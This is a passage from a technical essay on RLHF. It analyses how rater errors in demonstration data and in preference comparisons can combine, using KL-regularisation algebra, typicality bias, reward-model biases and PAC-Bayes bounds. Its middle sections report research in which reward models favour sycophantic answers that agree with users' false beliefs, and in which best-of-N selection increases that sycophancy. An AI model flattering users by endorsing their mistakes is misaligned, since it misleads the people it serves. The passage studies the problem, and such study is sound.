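Whether raters who accept confident falsehoods would also write them depends on why they accept them. If they believe a false claim, they may well repeat it in their own demonstrations, and the error reaches both datasets. If they only failed to check it, the error stays in the comparisons, because people who have to write an answer themselves will usually draw on what they know or look it up. Hosking and colleagues did not ask crowdworkers to write answers, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these two cases.

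A rater's overall impression of an answer can also affect unrelated judgements. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the facts had not changed. Raters don't form a first impression of their own drafts as they do of a stranger's work, so this error too probably affects judging more than writing.

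### Errors the raters never made

A flaw in the reward model may not come from the raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied how people and reward models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers used lists, that answer won 65.5 per cent of the time. An answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4 per cent of the time.

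These figures alone don't show that raters liked lists, since better answers might also have used more of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared them with the reward models' scores. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

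The reward models may have turned a weak pattern in the training data into a strong rule, or the people in the experiment may have had different tastes from those who labelled the original data. Either way, we can't conclude from a biased reward model that its raters were biased. For example, people chose the more flattering answer about half the time, but language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Demonstrations by the same people might contain no more flattery than users want, and the anchor could then resist an error that exists only in the reward model.

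Unstable judgements are another error that may not reach both datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues compared raters' harm scores for pairs of requests that meant the same thing but used different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls a score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Such swings add noise to the comparisons, but they don't correspond to anything in particular that a rater would write. They would affect both datasets only if most of the pool reacted to a certain wording in the same direction and also avoided or favoured that wording in their own answers.

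### Hedging in writing and in judging

Hedging is the best-documented candidate for an error shared by both datasets in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that telling raters to reward humility in comparisons contributed to the model's hedging, but they did not show that the raters also hedged in their demonstrations. They chose the pumpkin prompt to illustrate the flaw but did not report how often it occurred.

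Demonstrations for contractor-written prompts averaged 38 tokens (words or parts of words), and half had 18 or fewer. InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin was 97 words long. Most demonstrations were far too short to list every factor that might affect a cannonball, so InstructGPT probably did not learn that style of hedging mainly by imitating them. It could still have learned shorter hedges from them, such as "it depends."

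The researchers did not always favour hedging in their own guidance either. In the instructions for the final evaluations, they gave the example of a question that wrongly assumes a politician went to jail. They wrote that the answer should correct the assumption and not say "It's not totally clear". This guidance came after training, so it does not establish what raters read while making the comparisons, but it does show that the same team could ask for humility and also treat a hedge as a mistake, depending on the question.

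Evidence from other projects suggests the opposite of InstructGPT's. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the wording of chosen and rejected answers in preference datasets. Human raters were biased against "weakeners", phrases that express uncertainty, but did not favour "strengtheners", phrases that express certainty, which were slightly more common in the rejected answers. Raters seemed to prefer plain statements, and a reward model also scored these higher, with an average of 4.03 compared with 0.82 for strengthened ones.

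More recent reward models also penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the reward models it tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer contained a hedge. Penalising hedging would be desirable for a question like the pumpkin one, but it rewards unjustified confidence when the model does not know the answer.

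The reference model may instead lean toward hedging. According to *Relying on the Unreliable*, models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while base models and models with only instruction tuning used more weakeners. Instruction tuning usually means imitating example answers, as InstructGPT's reference model did. Base models show the same pattern without having seen those answers, so the weakeners could come from ordinary internet text rather than from a tendency of raters to hedge in their own writing while penalizing it in the answers they judge.

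If most raters dislike hedging, InstructGPT's instruction to reward humility would have had to overcome that dislike. It may have done so, since the researchers trained and supervised the raters closely, but this is conjecture. If it did, an instruction can reverse the direction of a common error, and developers could not use studies of other pools to predict how their own raters will behave.

### When the two errors disagree

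Suppose a prompt has two answers, one hedged and one direct. Let Δa be the anchor error for the hedged answer minus the anchor error for the direct one, and let Δe be the same difference for the reward error. A positive value means the error favours hedging. The anchor and reward errors favour the same answer if Δa and Δe have the same sign.

Suppose that an ideal reference model would hedge on 20 per cent of questions like the one about the pumpkin. If the actual reference model hedges on half of them, Δa = ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.8), or about 1.4. If it hedges on only 10 per cent, Δa is about −0.8. Now suppose the hedged answer should score 1 point lower than the direct answer, but the reward model scores it 1 point higher, so Δe is 2. The first reference model errs in the same direction as the reward model, toward hedging, while the second errs toward directness, which counteracts the reward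 model's error.

The same raters could bias length in opposite directions in the two datasets, because writing a long answer takes much more effort than choosing one. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, and OpenAI's summarisation contractors also preferred longer summaries. If InstructGPT's contractors shared this preference, their short demonstrations would have been shorter than the answers they preferred to read.

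However, the tasks may explain the brevity better. Demonstrations for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, more than twice the average for prompts the contractors wrote themselves, although the same team wrote both sets of demonstrations. Many prompts asked for a label or a fact from a passage, which takes only a few words. Nobody seems to have compared the length of the answers InstructGPT's contractors wrote with the length of the answers they preferred on the same prompts.

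Limited skill could also cause different errors in the two datasets. Judging is often easier than writing, so someone who writes clumsy demonstrations may still mark down clumsy answers in comparisons, and the reward model would then correct the reference model's clumsiness. People may also criticize faults in others' work that they overlook in their own, such as a missing source or an unexplained assumption.

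There is weak evidence that raters are hard on human writing. In the experiment on 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues included human-written reference answers alongside answers from four models. They report that the references received the lowest quality scores, but this was true only in the group that also checked for errors. The group that rated only quality gave the references 3.62 out of 5, below two of the models and above the other two. The raters had not written the references themselves, so the result cannot show whether they would reject their own work.

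The table shows where researchers have measured each kind of error. The last column is conjecture, because none of these studies measured the same people's errors on both tasks.

| Error | Measured in writing? | Measured in judging? | Likely relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing copied from examples | Yes | No | Mostly in demonstrations |
| Trust in confident answers | No | Yes | Mostly in comparisons |
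| False belief about a fact | No | Not separately from failure to check | Same direction |
| Mistaken idea of what "helpful" means | No | No | Same direction |
| Dislike of hedging | Only in models' output | Yes | Opposite, unless instructions change it |
| Preference for length | Short demonstrations, cause unclear | Yes | Opposite, if writers save effort |

Typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text, may skew both datasets in the same direction, since people also tend to write in familiar phrases.

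Researchers could test this with a simple experiment in which each rater writes answers to a set of prompts and, some weeks later, chooses between hedged and direct answers to similar prompts. They would then check whether raters who hedge more also choose hedged answers more often. A positive correlation across raters would not show that the pool errs in the same direction on both tasks. Suppose three raters hedge in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of their own answers and choose the hedged answer in 60, 70 and 80 per cent of comparisons. Their habits correlate perfectly, but if hedging is the right choice 40 per cent of the time, all three hedge too little when they write and reward hedging too much when they judge. To detect this, the researchers would need an independent standard for the right amount of hedging as well as data on both tasks.

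## What does a shared error do to the trained policy?

The anchor error and the reward error add together. If both favour the same bad answer, the trained policy gives that answer more often than it would with either error alone, and the KL divergence may be no larger than usual. The same algebra applies whether the errors come from shared raters or any other common cause.

### How the two errors combine

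The formula given earlier for the best policy follows from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With its constant written out, the formula for a fixed prompt is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives the same expression as in DPO, with c(x) = β log Z. Substituting it into the training objective cancels π_ref:

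E[r̂(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is largest when the last term is zero, which happens only at π = π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof. The result is older than RLHF. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) finds it in statistical physics and control theory, and writes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

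Substituting log π_ref = log π° + a and r̂ = r* + e into the logarithm of the formula gives

log π*(y) = [log π°(y) + r*(y)/β] + a(y) + e(y)/β − log Z

Apart from a constant, the bracket is the log-probability that an ideal reference model and the true reward would produce. The trained policy's log-probability is therefore off by a + e/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so their log-odds are off by Δa + Δe/β. In the earlier pumpkin example, where Δa was 1.4 and Δe was 2, the odds of hedging at β = 1 are about 30 times what they should be. With an ideal reference model, they would be about 7 times what they should be.

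Raising the coefficient β reduces the effect of the reward error but leaves the anchor error at full strength, and as β grows without limit the policy becomes the reference model, including its mistakes. When β is very small, the anchor error hardly matters. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates that at β = 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2 × 10^434. No real training run gets that far, but an anchor error that multiplies the odds by 4 is trivial in comparison. Sharing raters should therefore matter most to developers who set β high for the anchor's protection.

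Even a perfect reward model does not remove the anchor error. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make this point in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, using a two-answer version of the formula. They also sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length partly explains this, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1. They want the policy to match the proportions in which raters choose, so they count any uneven anchor as biased. But an uneven anchor has an anchor error only if the ideal reference model would divide the probability between the answers differently.

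### Two answers that deserve the same reward

Suppose two answers deserve the same reward and an ideal reference model would produce each half the time, but the reward model overrates one by 0.5. At β = 0.25, this error adds 0.5/0.25 = 2 to the log-odds of the overrated answer, so training multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. The table shows the result for three reference models.

| Anchor gives the overrated answer | Trained policy gives it | KL from the anchor | KL from an ideal anchor |
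|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 76% | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The 70 per cent anchor is what a shared pool might produce if its raters also wrote the overrated kind of answer too often. This anchor leads to the worst policy of the three but the smallest measured KL divergence, because it was already close to the bad policy. The last column shows the real distance, which developers cannot calculate without an ideal reference model.

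Adjusting β to reach a target divergence would make this worse. Moving the policy 0.33 nats from the 70 per cent anchor requires lowering β to about 0.11, and the policy then gives the overrated answer 99.5 per cent of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general formula for such changes. For any trait that an answer either has or lacks, training changes its frequency by

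p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's frequency in the reference model, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's answers with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, so a trait that is already very common cannot become much more so. In the table, the overrated answer gains 38 percentage points from the even anchor but only 25 from the 70 per cent anchor. Developers who looked only at the change from the reference model would think the second run had gone better.

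Shapira and colleagues applied their theory to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers had an instruction-tuned model write N answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. A reward error can therefore change direction from one prompt to the next, and its overlap with the anchor error may change too.

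They also derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic than its reference model. With the 70 per cent anchor above, this penalty would return the policy to 70 per cent rather than the ideal 50. It would cancel the reward error but leave the anchor error in place.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards will be more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since that person may hold the misconception in it. They did not test this conjecture, which concerns people who write prompts rather than demonstrations. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers both wrote prompts and judged answers.

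### A wide range of answers

If a model can give only two answers, its policy soon has little probability left to shift from one to the other. A model that can give many answers has more probability to shift, and its KL divergence can stay the same however closely the two errors are related.

Suppose all answers deserve the same reward. Suppose also that a and e have a joint normal distribution across the answers of an ideal reference model, and that e averages zero. Weighting a normal distribution by an exponential shifts its mean but leaves its variances and covariances unchanged. Weighting by exp(a) turns the ideal reference model into the actual one, which shifts the average reward error from 0 to Cov(a, e). Reinforcement learning then weights by exp(e/β), which adds Var(e)/β:

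average reward error of the trained policy = Cov(a, e) + Var(e)/β

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = Var(e) / (2β²)

Only the first formula includes the covariance. If both errors have a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, the average reward error is 1 when the two are unrelated and 1.6 when their correlation is 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats in both cases. At β = 0.1, the same correlation raises the average reward error only from 10 to 10.6, because the reward error's own contribution is much larger than the covariance.

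The reference model already has the extra 0.6 before reinforcement learning starts, so the divergence from the reference model does not include it. A more general result in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) has the same limitation. For rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, a policy's average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most σ√(2 KL), where σ measures the spread of the rewards. This limits how much overrating training can add, but not how much the reference model already had.

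A higher average reward error means that the policy favours overrated answers, which is not always a loss of quality. In this example there is no loss at all, because every answer deserves the same reward. If the true reward varies too, and is jointly normal with the two errors, the policy's average true reward differs from an ideally trained policy's by

Cov(a, r*) + Cov(e, r*)/β

Both terms are negative when both errors favour worse answers. If each covariance is −0.3 and β = 1, the policy loses 0.6 points of true reward, and the anchor causes half of that loss. If raters share a harmless preference, such as for a certain turn of phrase, the two errors can be strongly correlated without making the answers worse.

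### When the anchor disagrees with the raters

If the covariance is negative, the anchor partly corrects the reward model. In the table, the policy gave the overrated answer 76 per cent of the time when the anchor gave it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent with the even anchor. A shared pool could produce such an anchor if its raters wrote differently from how they judged, as they may with hedging and length.

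The correction has a fixed size, but the effect of the reward error grows as β falls. To bring the policy back to an even split, the anchor would have to give the overrated answer 12 per cent of the time at β = 0.25, and only 0.7 per cent at β = 0.1.

When the anchor and the comparisons disagree, the error may be in the anchor. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined such disagreements in DPO by comparing three reference models based on Llama-3-8B on the training pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by GPT-4. Even the strongest, which had already been through preference training, gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45 per cent of pairs.

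The policy learns less from pairs where the reference model favours the rejected answer, because DPO rewards improvement on the reference model even if the policy still favours that answer. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 3 nats and the policy favours it by 1. At β = 1, the weight on that pair has already fallen to 12 per cent of its maximum. They correct for this by treating the reference model as neutral on such pairs, which improved results on instruction-following benchmarks by an average of 41.2 per cent relative to ordinary DPO.

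The remedy makes sense if the labels are right. But if the raters made a mistake that the reference model does not share, the remedy removes the anchor's correction from the pairs that need it.

### A preference for typical text

Typicality bias is the best-measured case of a reward error that rises with the probabilities behind the anchor. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe it with the model

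r̂(x, y) = r*(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where α is the strength of the bias and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r*(x, y)/β)

In the exponent 1 + α/β, the 1 comes from the KL penalty and α/β comes from the raters' preference for likely text. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two equally good answers with reference probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent end up at 84 and 16 per cent. The exponent also amplifies the anchor's error, which contributes (1 + α/β) · a to the policy's log-probability instead of a. The bias would remain even with a perfect anchor, because raters would still favour its most typical answers.

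Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer, meaning the one to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability, was also rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

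The more typical of two equally correct answers may also have been clearer or more complete. If so, some of α reflects real quality rather than bias.

These estimates also can't go straight into the exponent, because the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Using α = 0.57 directly at β = 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7. For answers of 100 tokens, α must first be divided by 100, which gives an exponent of only 1.057. That still matters when whole answers differ greatly in probability, since it would widen a gap of 20 nats by about 1.1 nats.

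*Verbalized Sampling* also reports how often five smaller pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in four other datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Agreement across the five models |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork | People and AI | 58.8–61.7% |

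Chance would give 50 per cent, with a margin of about 2 points, so the lowest figure could be luck. The researchers did not match these pairs for correctness, so the models may have agreed with the labels partly because better answers are also more likely.

The probabilities in these tests came from pretrained models, not from models fine-tuned on the raters' demonstrations. The reward can therefore be correlated with the reference model's probabilities even if the two datasets share no raters. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer familiar, easily processed text, which is also common in pretraining data. A reference model built on a pretrained model probably still assigns high probability to much of the same text. Hiring separate teams for the two tasks would not remove this correlation. Sharing a team could add to it, but these results don't show by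 how much.

Typicality bias can contribute to mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving nearly the same answer when many would do. For example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing increased by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The trained models could evidently still produce varied answers, as one would expect if training had concentrated probability on the most likely answers without eliminating the others.

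Mode collapse is not inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can also be too diverse for their target, depending on the model and the dataset. If the reference model is too diverse, a mild typicality bias might even bring the policy closer to the target.

### Errors from the same base model

The reward model can also pick up errors from the pretrained model it was built on, whatever its raters prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships,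 such as "love", lower. The underlying language models' probabilities differed in the same way.

The researchers then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons. The gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Both reward models had learned from the same choices, so at least one must have departed from the raters' preferences. If developers build the reference model on the same base as a reward model, it is likely to share that model's bias. Christian and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias that comes through the KL penalty solves only half the problem, because the reward model has inherited it too.

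Training on about 100,000 or more comparisons largely eliminated the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

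## Which guarantees need an anchor independent of the reward data?

Several theorems use KL divergence to limit how far a policy's learned reward can exceed its true reward. One basic inequality holds for any anchor, but other guarantees can be false unless the anchor is independent of the random errors in the reward data. Even an independent anchor does not remove a mistake that all the raters make.

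### An inequality that holds for any anchor

Take any positive number λ and reweight the anchor's answers by exp(λe), where e is the reward error. Call the resulting distribution π_λ. Since a KL divergence is never negative,

0 ≤ KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λE_π[e] + ln E_ref[exp(λe)]

where E_π is an average over the policy's answers and E_ref an average over the anchor's. Rearranging gives the change-of-measure inequality:

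E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(λe)]) / λ

In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) traces the inequality to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. The derivation assumes nothing about where the anchor came from, so the inequality holds even if the same raters produced the anchor and the reward.

Consider again two equally good answers, one of which the reward model overrates by 0.5, with β = 0.25. Setting λ = 1/β = 4 gives these values:

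| | Even anchor | Anchor that gives the overrated answer 70% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| KL from the anchor | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| ln E_ref[exp(4e)] | 1.43 | 1.70 |
| Limit on the average reward error | 0.44 | 0.47 |

In both cases the trained policy's average reward error equals the limit. The 70 per cent anchor has the smaller KL but the larger limit, because the second term more than offsets the smaller KL. Developers can estimate the KL from the policy's answers, but they cannot calculate the second term without knowing the reward error.

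### The step that needs independence

We can limit the unknown term by treating the reward error as random noise. Suppose each answer's error e(y) has mean zero and scale σ, meaning that the average of exp(λe(y)) over the noise is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average equals this bound.

Suppose also that the developers fixed the anchor without seeing the noise. The anchor is then the same whatever values the noise takes, so one can average over the noise and over the anchor's answers in either order:

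E_noise E_ref[exp(λe)] = E_ref E_noise[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

A positive random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, ln E_ref[exp(λe)] is at most λ²σ²/2 + ln(1/δ), and the change-of-measure inequality becomes

E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln(1/δ)) / λ + λσ²/2

This holds for all policies at once, including one the developers trained on the noisy rewards, provided they chose λ beforehand. For a policy identical to the anchor, the best λ at δ = 0.05 gives a limit of 2.45σ.

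The guarantee can fail if the anchor depends on the reward errors. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers with independent normal errors, and the anchor always gives the answer with the largest error. A policy that copies this anchor has a KL of 0, so under the guarantee its error should exceed 2.45σ at most 5 per cent of the time. But the largest of 1,000 normal errors averages about 3.24σ and exceeds 2.45σ about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the anchor always gave one answer picked in advance, the error would exceed 2.45σ less than 1 per cent of the time.

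The change-of-measure inequality still holds in this example, but it is useless. All the anchor's probability is on one answer, so ln E_ref[exp(λe)]/λ equals that answer's error, and the inequality reduces to saying that the error is no larger than itself. The mistake was swapping the two averages even though the anchor depended on the noise.

One can repair the bound by measuring KL from a distribution fixed in advance, such as one that gives all 1,000 answers equal probability. The policy is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from that distribution, and the limit rises to 4.45σ with a suitable λ. The KL from the original anchor left out these 6.9 nats, which account for the search through 1,000 answers for the worst one. Rejection sampling can cause a smaller omission of the same kind, such as the 3.2 nats in the earlier best-of-64 example.

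The reward data can depend on the anchor without harm here. InstructGPT's comparisons depended on the models that produced the outputs, but those models existed before the contractors ranked anything, so they could not have adapted to random errors in the rankings. An anchor fine-tuned on the preferred answers, as in some uses of DPO, has adapted to such errors.

### McAllester's bound and the rule on priors

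The same swap appears in PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds the gap between performance on a sample and performance on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". David McAllester's classic 1999 bound concerns a learner who sees n independent examples, chooses a distribution Q over prediction rules, and draws a rule from Q for each prediction. The bound compares Q with a prior P, another distribution over rules, which the learner must fix without seeing the sample.

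Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, give it in this form for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ √[(KL(Q ‖ P) + ln((n + 2)/δ)) / (2n − 1)]

where L̂(Q) is the average loss on the sample and L(Q) is the average loss on new examples from the same source. With 10,000 examples, a KL of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, the loss on new examples exceeds the loss on the sample by at most 0.075.

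A poor prior makes the KL large and the bound weak, but the bound is still true. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) point out in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* that the prior may even depend on the distribution that the sample came from, as long as it does not depend on the sample itself.

Rivasplata and colleagues show where the proof uses this requirement. They prove a more basic inequality that holds for any prior, even one computed from the whole sample. The inequality contains an exponential average, much like E_ref[exp(λe)], which still needs a bound. The usual way to bound it is to swap the order of the averages over rules and over samples, which requires a prior that does not depend on the sample.

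### A prior over policies is not an anchor over answers

The KL from an RLHF run measures something different from the KL in McAllester's formula, so we can't treat the reference model as the prior and put the RLHF value into the formula. McAllester (2013) explains in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* that the guarantee covers distributions over rules rather than individual rules. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, describes the version for reinforcement learning, in which each rule is a complete policy and the prior is a distribution over a class of policies, chosen before anyone sees the data. The reference model in RLHF is a single policy, and it assigns probabilities to answers rather than to policies.

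The two KLs can differ greatly in size. Alquier describes a small image classifier with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1. If the prior treats all settings of the weights as equally likely, any single setting has a KL of about 693,000 nats. With 10,000 training images, the limit on the error rate is about 5.9, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, but the formula gives 5.9.) By comparison, the KL between answers in Bai and colleagues' training runs typically stayed below 100 nats.

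If the weights can take any value and the prior spreads its probability smoothly, a single trained model has an infinite KL from the prior, so users of PAC-Bayes bounds usually add random noise to the weights. Two models with very different weights can also give the same answers with the same probabilities, in which case the KL between their answers is zero. A developer whose policy's answers are 20 nats from its anchor's therefore has no reason to put 20 into McAllester's formula, which uses the KL between distributions over weights.

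The noise bound derived above is a closer match, because each answer corresponds to a rule and the noise in its score to the sampling error. The anchor then serves as the prior, so it has to be independent of the reward data.

### Priors that learn from data

PAC-Bayes researchers have found ways to use data in the prior without invalidating the bound. The simplest, which Alquier credits to Matthias Seeger, is to split the sample, use one part to choose the prior, and measure the loss only on the rest. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, stress that the learner can still train on the whole sample, because the prior needs to be independent only of the examples used to measure the loss.

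Splitting the data can make a bound much tighter. Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a classification problem with 100 examples in which even the best prior that used no data gave a bound above 1. When they used the first 24 examples to choose the prior, the bound fell to about 0.15. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their data-dependent priors gave a bound of 11 per cent on the error rate, compared with 46 per cent for the best previously published bound.

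Dziugaite and Roy's method uses the whole sample for both purposes, but restricts how much the prior can depend on any one example. A procedure for choosing a prior is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). For losses between 0 and 1, Dziugaite and Roy prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P(S)) + ln(4√n/δ)) / n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

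Here P(S) is the prior chosen from the sample S, and kl is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities L̂(Q) and L(Q). The gap between the two losses is at most the square root of half the right-hand side.

The terms in ε loosen the bound to account for the prior's dependence on the sample. Suppose that n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, and a private prior with ε = 0.1 reduces the KL from 1,000 nats to 100. The limit on the gap then falls from 0.22 to 0.09. With ε = 1 and the same KL, the limit would be 0.51, which is worse than the 0.22 from a prior that doesn't use the data. Dziugaite and Roy note that the best ε is often much less than 1, and that such strong privacy can be difficult to achieve.

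Rivasplata and colleagues also analyse a prior that weights rules in proportion to exp(−γL̂), so rules with a lower loss on the sample get more weight. This prior resembles an anchor tilted toward the answers that the comparisons favour. When Q equals this prior, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, their bound limits the gap to 0.10 for γ = 100, but to a useless 4.1 for γ = 10,000. A prior can therefore depend on the data used to measure the loss and still give a useful guarantee, if the dependence is weak and the bound accounts for it.

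By analogy, developers could set aside some comparisons to shape the anchor and train the reward model on the rest. Random errors in one part would be independent of random errors in the other, so the swap would be valid for that noise.

### Why a common error survives

Splitting and privacy deal with random errors in a particular sample, but a mistake that every rater makes appears in every part of it.

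Write the reward error as e = b + noise, where b(y) is the common error for answer y. If the anchor is independent of the noise, the swap is still valid, but the average of exp(λe(y)) over the noise now includes a factor of exp(λb(y)). The bound becomes

E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_ref[exp(λb)]) / λ + λσ²/2

Collecting more comparisons reduces σ but doesn't change b. If the overrating of 0.5 in the earlier example is a common error, the new term adds 0.36 to the limit for the even anchor and 0.42 for the 70 per cent anchor. A shared pool increases this term if it puts more of the anchor's probability on answers the raters overrate. An anchor from unrelated raters would not reduce the term to zero, since even a good reference model sometimes gives overrated answers.

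A differentially private prior does not help either. It limits the influence of single examples, but an error shared by the raters appears in so many examples that replacing one makes almost no difference. Privacy for single examples is also much weaker than privacy for raters. InstructGPT's 40 contractors compared outputs for 33,207 prompts, an average of 830 each. If a procedure were private with ε = 0.01 for each prompt, replacing all of one contractor's work could still change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to exp(8.3), or about 4,000.

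Drawing the prior from older data has the same limitation. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) gives earlier tasks and recorded behaviour as possible sources for a prior. It does not deal with human raters, but if the same pool labelled the earlier tasks, the raters' shared errors would be in that data too.

McAllester's bound still holds when the raters share a mistake, but it doesn't limit the error that mistake causes. The new examples in L(Q) come from the same source as the sample, so the same kind of rater labels them. A low L(Q) means the model will agree with those raters on new examples, including where they are wrong.

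Sharing a team, even without sharing data, matters most for errors specific to that team, as opposed to random slips or mistakes that every rater makes. Suppose developers hire raters at random and want the reward to match the average judgement of everyone they might have hired. Any one team's average will differ somewhat from that. If raters' scores for an answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, a 40-person team's average will typically be off by 0.5/√40, or about 0.08. These deviations average zero over all the teams the developers could have hired, so they count as noise in the bound. But if the same team wrote the demonstrations, the anchor may already have learned that team's deviations, and then the swap fails even if no comparison influenced the anchor.

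| Source of error | Same team makes the comparisons | Separate team, hired the same way |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's random slips | Independent of the anchor | Independent of the anchor |
| The team's difference from the average rater | Can also affect the anchor | Independent of the anchor |
| A mistake that most raters make | Can also affect the anchor | Can also affect the anchor |

This classification is an inference from the proof, not a published result. It also assumes that raters' habits carry over from judging to writing, which nobody has established. If they do not, a shared team could be as good as two separate ones for this purpose.

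### What published RLHF bounds assume

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse a reward model that learns from one set of answers and then scores a policy that produces different ones. The reward part of their bound is

|E_π[e]| ≤ C √(E_D[e²])

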